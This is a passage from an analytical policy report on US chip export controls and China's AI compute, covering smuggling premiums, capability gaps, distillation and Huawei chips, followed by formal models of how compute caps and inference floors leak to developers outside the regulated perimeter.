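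By October the premium came to about $275,000 a chip. The premium, spread over the chip's working life, roughly measures the shadow price for developers that paid it. This measure may be too low, because a chip they could own openly would be worth more to them. Nvidia doesn't support smuggled servers, and many Chinese technology companies won't hold them for fear of US sanctions. But the prices come from unnamed traders in a small market. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* describes even higher offers in November, but these were unverified and some of the sellers may have been scammers.

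Prices for the older H200 chip are harder to interpret. An eight-chip server cost more than $900,000 in China at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier, even though the US now licenses H200 sales. Part of the increase is due to the worldwide shortage, since H200 rents had also risen steeply outside China. Another part is due to the Chinese government, which, according to Tom's Hardware, is withholding approval for large imports while about 600,000 H200s sit in storage in Hong Kong. A Chinese developer that can't get an H200 may therefore be bound by its own government's controls.

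The price of renting compute in China has risen along with the price of buying chips. Dagens PS's *Förbjudna Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden*, citing the Financial Times in June 2026, reports that renting compute used to be cheaper in China than in the US but now often costs as much or more.

### Shortages, delays and rationing

Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. These cards comply with US rules but suit only the simpler parts of AI work. Chinese customers have also ordered more than six million RTX Pro 5500s, a new card that complies with the rules, although Nvidia can reportedly make at most three million in 2027. These orders exaggerate demand, because some buyers expect to receive only 5% to 10% of what they ask for and so have good reason to ask for far more than they need.

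Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, has discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe. A source told CNBC that under one proposal, Moonshot would pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Cloud companies and their lenders charge for the risk that Congress will ban such rentals, which can raise a developer's costs before any ban passes.

Developers' public statements are more guarded. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors in autumn 2026 that they expect Chinese AI laboratories to rely more and more on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The gloomiest remarks in the article come from Bob Chen, an investor, who thinks the latest chip rules and American efforts to stop models being copied amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term.

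DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors in a private session in July 2026, and a transcript leaked. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) relays his remark that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That would be around 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, though DeepSeek also uses Nvidia chips.

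DeepSeek has also had to ration its services. In February 2025 it temporarily stopped taking new payments from developers who used its models, citing a shortage of servers. This is weak evidence of the controls' effect, because its R1 model had become famous only weeks before and the sudden demand would have strained most companies.

A delay in training is stronger evidence. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. A binding control would be expected to slow a developer in this way, by pushing it to use inferior chips. But Beijing also encourages companies to buy domestic chips, so US controls may not have caused the whole delay.

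The controls have mattered much less to Chinese companies that build products on other firms' models. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told AFP that few of these companies train their own models, and that those few don't need very powerful chips.

### China's share of the world's compute

About 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The US share of new compute was 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average.

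ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) counts chips from every source, including some that Chinese companies rent abroad, and arrives at a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add about a fifth to this. A companion piece by ChinaTalk reaches almost the same total by estimating how much work the chips have to do. This agreement depends on the companion piece's assumption that only 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment. At 30%, the same method would give 1.9 million, and at 10% it would give 5.6 million.

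If four-fifths of China's chips really are idle, some of the shortage must come from chips being too unreliable to use or held by organizations other than the developers who need them.

China might have had a small share of world compute even without controls, because its companies have less money. Epoch AI finds that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that China's major technology companies would invest $102 billion in 2026, compared with $764 billion for the major American ones. The Chinese companies' share of that combined investment is 12%, close to China's share of compute. Perhaps Chinese companies would have bought few extra chips without controls, or perhaps they invest less because they can't buy the chips they want. The price premium favours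 the second explanation, at least for the companies that pay it, because a company that simply lacked money wouldn't pay $2.8 million for a $600,000 server.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones despite this difference in compute. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

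More recent measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed models are American, so these comparisons are a reasonable proxy for the gap between the countries. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models since January at four months, or eight points on its capabilities index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

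One way to measure such a lag is to find when a leading model first reached the follower's score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. These lags are imprecise because the top score rises in jumps and each score has a wide margin of error. The gap can also look larger in points than in months. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

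The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a similar gap in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In attacks on simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

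| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models and the American frontier, general ability | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |

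The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is at the top of AISI's range. The two organisations use different tasks, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened. But AISI warned that its result didn't show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

The newsletter Interconnects AI notes that US government evaluators use some benchmarks that Epoch AI does not, including a private one, and that the choice of benchmarks also greatly affects the size of the gap. Both groups test models in simple standard setups rather than with the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

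### How long a fixed cap delays a capability

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling for everyone, which is one reason to doubt that a gap of four to seven months means the controls hardly bind.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a developer spending the same amount gets better performance than before. Small developers can therefore reach older capabilities, while large ones use the same improvements to surpass them.

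Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. Pilz and colleagues cite a study in which the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold fall each year. For language models, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That is a yearly fall of nearly threefold, with a range from 1.8-fold to just over fivefold.

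Suppose a rule limits a developer to 10²⁵ operations for a training run, and a certain capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. Let *R* be the ratio between them, which is 10, and let *g* be the factor by which the requirement falls each year. The cap delays the capability by

*T* = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Cap no longer prevents it after |
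|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |

If algorithms improved 1.8-fold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the same cap would hold for almost four years. The uncertainty about algorithms matters more than a moderate change in the cap, because halving the cap would make it hold only about eight months longer at a threefold rate and five months longer at a sixfold rate.

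The calculation assumes that the capped developer gets every improvement as soon as it exists. The developer can copy published methods, but it needs compute to run the experiments that find new ones. Cunningham thinks the final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute that goes into a model. A cap on total compute could therefore cause a longer delay than a cap on single runs.

#### From compute to months behind the leader

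How far a follower is behind the leader differs from how long it waits for a particular capability, because the leader keeps advancing. Suppose leading developers quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third. Together, these are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute each year. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute, growing at the same rate, would then be ln 16 / ln 12 = 1.1 years behind, or about 13 months.

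Heffernan attributes a very similar estimate to the Institute for Progress: a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers didn't copy from American models. The actual lead, on the same account, is about six and a half months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) assumes a larger effect, treating a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years. By any of these estimates, a very large difference in compute amounts to a modest number of months because the frontier is moving so quickly. A developer could therefore be only a few months behind and still pay a high price for more chips.

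If two developers started level and one's compute stayed fixed while the other's kept quadrupling, the gap between them would grow to about seven months after one year and 13 months after two. That hasn't happened between the US and China, partly because China's compute has kept growing through domestic production, licensed sales, smuggling and rental abroad.

### Distillation

A developer can distil another company's model by training its own on that model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning. The original model needed a great deal of compute to learn these, but the new one doesn't have to rediscover them by trial and error.

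OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models in February 2026, and the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" in April, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Toner (2026) noted in Senate testimony that Google has also reported attempts to distil its models. The companies have an obvious interest in blaming copying for their rivals' success, and China's embassy called accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

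Epoch AI's figures do suggest that better algorithms aren't the whole explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the capabilities index in January 2026, after a training run of about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. For algorithmic progress alone to explain this elevenfold difference, the compute needed to reach a given score would have to fall more than a hundredfold a year, far faster than any of the estimates above. Distillation could account for some of the difference. So could an error in the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative, or a decision by OpenAI to use its compute on something the index doesn't measure.

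Heffernan reports the Institute for Progress's view that distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of the lead that compute alone would give the US. It is hard to know how reliable this estimate is, because copying published methods well would also narrow the gap.

A developer that relies on distillation needs access to a better model, so it can follow closely but will struggle to take the lead. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, worries that the advantage could still last if Chinese companies use models they have distilled to speed up their own research. MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accused, claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

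The chips that got through also narrow the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress says DeepSeek trained some of its best-known models on American chips that it bought legally because the US was slow to restrict them. The measured gap therefore reflects the controls as the US wrote and enforced them, and is weak evidence of what controls with no loopholes or smuggling would have done.

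### Working with fewer and weaker chips

Chinese developers have also changed what they build. Many now use sparse models, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. A common approximation for training compute is six operations per active parameter (a parameter is one of the model's internal numbers) per token of training text. LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion of them at a time. Cunningham estimates that training it on 35 trillion tokens took

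6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

If every parameter had been active, it would have taken 33 times as many. This figure overstates the saving, because a company without sparse methods would have built a smaller model. American developers use sparse models too, so the method does more to help Chinese developers get more out of their compute than to help them catch up. Sparse models also need a lot of memory to hold the inactive parameters, and Meituan found that memory was the main bottleneck on its domestic chips.

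#### Training across several sites

A developer that can't assemble enough chips in one place can split a training run across several sites. Normally the chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. If each site instead trains separately for many steps before sharing its updates, slower links between cities may be enough, though the resulting model may be worse.

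In December 2025 China switched on a computing network that connects 40 cities. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, repeats the claim that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That claim is much weaker evidence than a finished frontier model would be. Cunningham points out that Chinese chips from different makers use incompatible software and number formats, so developers can't easily combine them in one training run, though they can use them for separate experiments.

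#### Domestic chips

Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. LongCat is a competent model but well behind the frontier. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training the next Qwen models on its own chips.

Developers who use Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's give up more in training than in inference. By Cunningham's estimates, one of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips does as much inference as three to five Huawei chips, but as much frontier training as eight to ten. A cluster of 50,000 Huawei chips could train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of China's strongest, in about 49 days (range 33 to 146). The same number of Nvidia chips could in theory do it in about five. Software widens the gap.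 Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

Huawei's low chip output is a bigger problem than the quality of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The main obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Huawei has been using up stocks of foreign-made memory, and if it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

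Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capacity of Huawei's largest known AI data centre at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

### Have the controls bought time or spurred substitution?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations believes that the controls work and that China's compute shortage will get worse, because demand is growing much faster than Huawei can build chips. He calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress also supports the controls and blames their disappointing results on late rules and weak enforcement. Anthropic wants them tightened so that the US doesn't "make it easier for the CCP to catch up". Anthropic competes with the developers the controls restrain, but McGuire and the Institute for Progress reach much the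 same view independently.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China's abundant energy would let its companies get by with a larger number of less efficient chips, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*. A Huawei executive said in August 2025 that domestic chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*). Both have a commercial interest, since Huang wants to sell chips to China and Huawei wants to replace Nvidia's. Zhang Yi, founder of the Chinese research firm iiMedia, expects acute pressure on model training in the short term, but thinks the move to domestic chips will become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together. Cunningham thinks the controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design models rather than whether they can build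 them.

These views conflict less than they seem to. The controls bind a developer that redesigns its model to suit Huawei chips because it can't get Nvidia's. The remaining disagreement is about how much time the controls gain the US, and whether they also help to create a stronger Chinese chip industry.

The evidence favours McGuire on the short-term question. Cheap electricity doesn't help Huawei make memory, and the premium on Nvidia servers rose sharply in 2026 even as Huawei's output nearly doubled, which suggests that Huawei's chips are not yet good substitutes for Nvidia's. The long-term claim is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, and the controls have surely helped. But China was investing in its own chips well before the AI boom,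 as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes, and nobody knows how large the industry would be without the controls.

Better data could settle much of this. If Beijing let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, we could see whether developers still chose Huawei chips for their most important training runs. Records of which chips they used at each stage of training would also help, since companies often say "training" without saying whether they mean the expensive first stage or later adjustments. The capability gap over 2027 will be informative too, because the November rule on remote access, tougher enforcement against smugglers and new defences against distillation are all taking effect at about the same time. If the gap grew towards 13 months, that would support the view that leaks and copying had been hiding the effect of the controls. If it stayed at four to seven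 months while B300s remained scarce, the controls would be delaying developers less than their supporters think. Data on Huawei's output with Chinese-made memory would also be useful, since that output would have to rise far above Epoch AI's forecast of 1% of Nvidia's before domestic chips could replace those the controls withhold.

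## How restraint on some developers shifts work to others

When a control makes one developer use less compute, others can often use more. If a cap forced the leading American developers to give up chips, a start-up, a foreign rival or a bank could buy them. The cap's effect on the overall pace of AI research would depend on how much compute shifted to others in this way.

Let Δ be the fall in R&D compute inside the regulated perimeter. The leakage rate, *L*, is the rise in R&D compute outside the perimeter divided by Δ, so total R&D compute falls by

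(1 − *L*)Δ.

Suppose a cap removes 100,000 chips' worth of R&D and the leakage rate is 0.3. Other developers then add 30,000 chips' worth, so the total falls by 70,000. At a rate of 1, the cap changes only who does the research. The rate could exceed 1 if other developers expanded by more than the capped developers cut back, or be negative if other developers cut back too.

### What happens to the chips a developer doesn't buy

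The price of chips is the most direct cause of leakage. When some buyers have to buy less, sellers cut the price to find other customers, and the lower price also discourages some production.

Let *S* be total supply and *U* the amount that unconstrained buyers purchase. If the price falls by 1%, unconstrained buyers purchase *e*% more and suppliers produce *s*% less. These two numbers are the elasticities of demand and supply. Now a control makes the constrained buyers purchase Δ fewer chips, and the price falls by a fraction *q*. Unconstrained buyers take *eUq* more chips and suppliers make *sSq* fewer. The market balances when these two responses add up to the missing purchases:

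*eUq* + *sSq* = Δ, so *q* = Δ / (*eU* + *sS*).

The leakage rate is the extra purchases, *eUq*, divided by Δ:

*L* = *eU* / (*eU* + *sS*).

The table applies this to a market with a supply of 100, where unconstrained buyers buy 50 and *e* is 1. The constrained buyers cut their purchases by 10.

| Supply elasticity *s* | Price fall | Extra chips bought by others | Fall in production | Leakage rate |
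|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4% | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |

If suppliers make the same number of chips whatever the price, other buyers will use every chip that the constrained buyers give up. The formula is exact only for small changes, but this conclusion also holds for large ones, as long as the price can fall far enough to sell every chip.

Over a year or so, the real market is probably close to the top row. Anthropic generally buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which suggests suppliers can't adjust their output much faster than that. In a shortage like that of 2026, the price might not need to fall, because the next buyer in the queue would take the chips. Over several years, chipmakers that expected a lasting cap would build fewer factories, and leakage would decline. They would have much less reason to build fewer for a pause they expected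 to end within a year.

The formula counts chips, but the leakage rate is about R&D compute. Chips that a bank buys to run a customer-service model, for example, add nothing to R&D. If the capped developers would have used all their lost chips for R&D, but the new buyers use only half of theirs that way, a leakage rate of 0.5 for chips becomes 0.25 for R&D compute.

If a pacing rule led American developers to give up chips, current export controls would keep most of those chips from Chinese companies, except through smuggling, licensed sales or rental abroad. The chips would go mainly to firms in the US and friendly countries that the rule didn't cover. Export controls therefore reduce leakage from an American pacing rule to China, but not to American start-ups below the rule's threshold.

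The same formula applies to the export controls, with Chinese companies as the constrained buyers. The controls may have done little to reduce the world's total compute, because American companies were eager to buy the chips. That helps a government that wants to keep ahead of China, but it would be a failure for one that wants to slow AI development everywhere.

### Why a floor on use leaks less than a limit on buying

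A limit on how many chips a developer can buy or rent leaves more for its rivals. An external-inference floor does not, because a developer that moves 10 units of compute from research to customers still owns or rents those units. Its rivals have no more chips to buy or rent than before, and the price doesn't fall.

A cap on R&D with no floor is somewhere in between. The developer could use its spare chips to serve customers or rent them to a developer outside the perimeter, much as SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic. A developer with long cloud contracts would be keen to rent out its spare chips, since it would owe its providers the money anyway. A floor prevents this only if the rule counts compute that serves the developer's own models and excludes bare chips rented to someone else.

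Even a well-written floor could leak through the market for inference. The 10 units now serving customers would make AI services cheaper. If customers responded by using 6 more units in total, other providers would lose the remaining 4 units of business. If those providers then rented their idle chips to an uncapped developer for research, the leakage rate would be 0.4. This effect would be small in a market like 2026's, when customers wanted more inference than they could get, but it would grow if every frontier developer had to serve far more customers at once.

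A floor also affects how many chips a developer buys later. A chip that can do little research is worth less to the developer, which might order fewer next year and leave more for its rivals. But the AI Futures Project's suggested floors would require 19 chips for customers and safety research for each chip used for capabilities work. A developer with plenty of customers might therefore order more chips, which would raise the price for everyone outside the perimeter and make leakage through the chip market negative.

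### Customers, investors and staff

So far, outsiders have bought more chips only because the price fell. A control on their rivals could also make them want more chips at any given price, for example because they gain customers or investors. Let this additional demand be *a* times Δ. The leakage rate becomes

*L* = (*eU* + *a* · *sS*) / (*eU* + *sS*).

With *s* = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, an *a* of 0.4 raises the leakage rate from 0.5 to 0.7. If *a* is above 1, the rate is also above 1, and the control increases total compute. But when *s* is zero, the rate stays at 1 whatever *a* is, because new investment can only bid up the price of a fixed number of chips.

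Customers are one source of this extra demand. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) find in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* that most users never directly face the price difference between American and Chinese models, because many services have a free version, and that Chinese models have largely closed the gap in the number of languages they support. If so, many users would switch to a Chinese model once it was clearly better or easier to get, since neither price nor language would do much to stop them. Businesses that pay by use could also leave an American developer quickly, since many of Anthropic's contracts require little or no notice.

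An inference floor should help a restrained developer keep its customers at first, because the developer can serve more of them at lower prices. It would start to lose them when its models looked outdated compared with its rivals'.

In a chip shortage, the rival has to take some of the compute for its new customers' inference from its own R&D. Its research capacity grows only later, when it spends the new revenue on chips. Switching to an open-weight model does much less to fund research, because a customer that runs the model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing.

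Investors would probably move their money to uncapped developers more quickly than customers would switch to them. A cap lowers the profit investors can expect from a capped developer and raises it for an uncapped one. But new money adds to R&D compute only as fast as suppliers can provide chips and data centres.

Researchers may leave a developer that cuts the compute for their experiments, and Noam Shazeer may have left Google for this reason. The AI Futures Project's floors would cut compute for capabilities work by about nine-tenths at a developer like OpenAI, and a start-up not covered by the floors might be able to offer an ambitious researcher more compute. Some of these researchers could instead move to safety research, for which the floors would reserve a quarter of the compute.

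The leakage rate measures only compute, so it leaves out most of the effect of staff moving between developers. A researcher who knows which experiments failed at OpenAI can save a new employer from repeating them. The new employer then makes faster progress with the same number of chips.

### Buying training data from a restrained rival

A developer outside the perimeter can also distil a restrained developer's model. The compute used to answer its queries is counted as external inference but contributes to the outside developer's R&D. This kind of leakage does not require any chips outside the perimeter.

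Chinese companies can use American models through subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, published in July 2026, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because export law didn't restrict AI services to such subsidiaries, although the licence requirement for chips does cover them. A Chinese company that can't buy chips may therefore still be able to buy AI services that run on them.

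The American companies have their own rules against this. Google allows customers in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids them to distil its models. OpenAI blocks access in China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. According to the Atlantic Council, OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba in June over suspected distillation. The suspensions show that OpenAI can catch some of these customers, but not what share.

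RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues in *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) that technical defences alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, even if they make it more expensive or lower the quality of the resulting models. It suggests that broader policy tools may be needed.

An inference floor would strengthen those incentives by making answers cheaper. A 70% floor would move about 340,000 H100-equivalents from research to serving customers at a developer with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. If rivals bought 1% of this extra inference to make training data, they would be using 3,400 H100-equivalents all year. That is more than four times what a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence under the American rule on remote access.

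The AI Futures Project's ban on buying AI-generated data would not stop this, because it would apply to the restrained developers and these buyers are not among them. To prevent it, the seller would have to identify its customers and monitor how they used the model. A developer under a floor has a reason not to monitor them closely, since every sale counts towards the share it must serve, although the possibility that a buyer is a rival gives it some reason to do so.

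### When users leave supervised channels

RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (September 2026) presents a formal model of demand for AI, whereas most analysis of AI controls concerns supply, such as export restrictions, licences and limits on hardware. In the model, organisations and individuals choose among several channels for getting AI based on their relative costs. Society can monitor only the governed channels. Policies change the relative costs, and the report examines when they steer people towards governed channels as intended, when they accomplish little, and when they backfire by speeding up the uncontrolled spread of AI.

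An invented example, separate from RAND's model, shows how a change in cost could lead to any of these results. A hundred companies choose between a supervised cloud service and an open-weight model on their own machines. The open-weight model is $3,000 a month cheaper than the cloud service for the company best suited to it, and $7,000 a month more expensive for the company least suited to it. The other companies are spread evenly between these two, so 30 companies find the open-weight model cheaper and use it.

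If the government adds $2,000 a month to the cost of running an open-weight model, 20 of the 30 companies using one switch to the supervised service. If it instead adds $2,000 a month to the cost of the supervised service, perhaps through identity checks and reporting, 20 companies move the other way and 50 now use the open-weight model. The second policy backfires because it drives companies out of the channel that the government can see. Neither policy would change any company's choice if every company preferred one option by more than $2,000 a month.

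*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises the same concern about rules built into hardware, warning that overly detailed requirements could impose compliance costs that push users towards ungoverned alternatives. Those alternatives would remain available for a long time because chips already in use would keep working outside any new hardware controls. The paper still favours such controls, arguing that they can make evasion more costly and complicated even if some people manage it.

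RAND's model is about those who adopt AI, who differ from developers in several ways, but its reasoning about relative costs applies to both. A duty on developers inside the perimeter makes working outside it more attractive, and enforcement against smugglers or unlicensed data centres makes it less attractive. A government that tightened duties without tightening enforcement would be more likely to push work outside the perimeter.

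The size of adopters' response carries over less well to developers. Thousands of companies can switch AI suppliers gradually, while each of the handful of frontier developers will move a large amount of research or none. Moving is also much harder for developers. An adopter may need only a new contract, but a developer needs a data centre and staff, and a well-drafted law at home would still cover its research abroad. Raising costs where the controls apply would therefore probably cause few established American developers to move in the short term. It could much more easily sway a founder who hasn't yet decided where to set up a company.

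Controlling who can use AI is also a different aim from limiting developers' R&D compute. A policy that brought every user into supervised cloud services would succeed at the first but leave that compute unchanged.

Even if the rules stay the same, the number of actors near the point where an AI capability is worth its cost grows over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models actors that weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it, so more of them find it worth having as that cost falls. In an early example from Pilz and colleagues, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

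Sytsma argues that export controls and cloud rules make a capability more expensive to acquire, which delays its spread for a limited time. Governments can extend the delay by investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors to monitor rises. He would use the time to protect the other inputs a person needs to cause harm with an AI capability, because those may stay scarce after the models have become common. His argument also applies to a pacing rule, since a developer too small to matter when the government decides whom the rule covers may be able to build a dangerous model a few years later.

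### How much followers depend on the leader

Through leakage, restraint on some developers leads others to do more. Copying has the opposite effect, because followers who learn from the leader have less to learn when the leader slows down. The AI Futures Project uses this to argue that the US should pace its own companies even if China does nothing, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms and models to steal.

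The group puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that if the US halted, China would take about a year to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The group gives no calculation for the year, but a simple model shows what that estimate implies.

Measure progress in months of the leader's normal pace, and let the lead be *G* months. The leader slows to a fraction *v* of its normal pace, where *v* = 0 is a complete halt. Let *k* be the share of the follower's pace that depends on the leader. The follower then advances at (1 − *k*) + *kv*. Each month the lead shrinks by the difference between the two paces, which is (1 − *k*)(1 − *v*), so the follower catches up after

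*T* = *G* / ((1 − *k*)(1 − *v*)) months.

If the leader is six months ahead and *k* = 0.5, the follower catches up 12 months after the leader halts completely. If the leader only slows to half its normal pace, catching up takes 24 months.

In both cases, the leader has delayed the frontier by 12 months when the follower catches up. In general, the delay is (1 − *v*)*T*, which simplifies to *G* / (1 − *k*). The total delay is therefore the same whether the leader uses up its lead quickly with a halt or slowly with a mild restraint. The table shows this delay in months.

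| Lead | Follower independent (*k* = 0) | *k* = 1/3 | *k* = 1/2 | *k* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 8 months | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |

The AI Futures Project's estimate of a one-year American lead implies that between a third and two-thirds of Chinese developers' pace depends on American developers. The size of the lead agrees fairly well with recent measurements, but the degree of dependence is much harder to measure.

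China's supply of chips offers a rough check on whether Chinese developers could close a six-month gap in a year without new American models. If compute and better algorithms together produce a twelvefold gain each year at the frontier, as assumed earlier, a six-month lead is a factor of about 3.5. Huawei's expected output for 2026, plus the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, would raise China's total compute, as estimated by ChinaTalk, by about half. Algorithms would then have to become about 2.3 times as efficient in the same year, compared with nearly threefold a year for the whole field before any halt. A year therefore looks reasonable if Chinese developers' compute grows at about the same rate as China's total. If one company could quadruple its compute in a year, perhaps because the state gave it other companies' chips, it would close the gap in under 11 months with no algorithmic progress.

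The estimate may be too long for another reason. A halt would stop new American models from appearing, but Chinese companies could keep distilling the existing ones, especially if an inference floor made them cheaper to use. This help would fade only as the Chinese companies caught up. They might therefore keep nearly their full pace until then, and the delay would be closer to the four to eight months of the American lead. After that, China would struggle to pull ahead because it would have no better models to distill.

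Public comparisons probably understate American developers' lead over Chinese developers. They cover released models, and an American developer may have a better one that it hasn't released. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, but they have less compute to train them.

Theft could make the US lead over China almost irrelevant. The AI Futures Project believes that American companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined foreign state, so China could obtain very powerful models soon after they are trained. If the companies improved their security quickly while holding capabilities back, the US might even have a larger lead when the most powerful systems arrived. But a compute rule alone wouldn't make them use the time for security.

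China's response is uncertain too. The AI Futures Project hopes that China might also slow down out of concern for its own safety, but China could equally see a chance to take the lead and invest more. The group says the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance seemed imminent. To do so in time, the US would have to notice the danger using measurements that can easily be wrong by a few months, and allow for the months that a new training run takes. A cautious government would therefore have to end a pause well before the year was up.

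### Why risk can rise while compute falls

A government that restrains AI development usually wants less risk, and R&D compute is only a proxy for that. Suppose each unit of R&D compute inside the perimeter carries a risk *r*, and each unit outside carries a risk *r*′. When R&D inside falls by Δ and the leakage rate is *L*, total risk changes by

Δ(*Lr*′ − *r*).

A control raises total risk if *r*′, the risk per unit of compute outside it, is more than 1/*L* times *r*, the risk per unit inside it, where *L* is the leakage rate. Suppose a control cuts compute inside it by 100 units and the leakage rate is 0.5, so 50 units move outside and total compute falls by 50. If each unit carries a risk of 1 inside and 3 outside, the risk inside falls by 100 and the risk outside rises by 150, so total risk rises by 50. With a leakage rate of 0.2, the risk outside would rise by only 60, and total risk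 would fall by 40.

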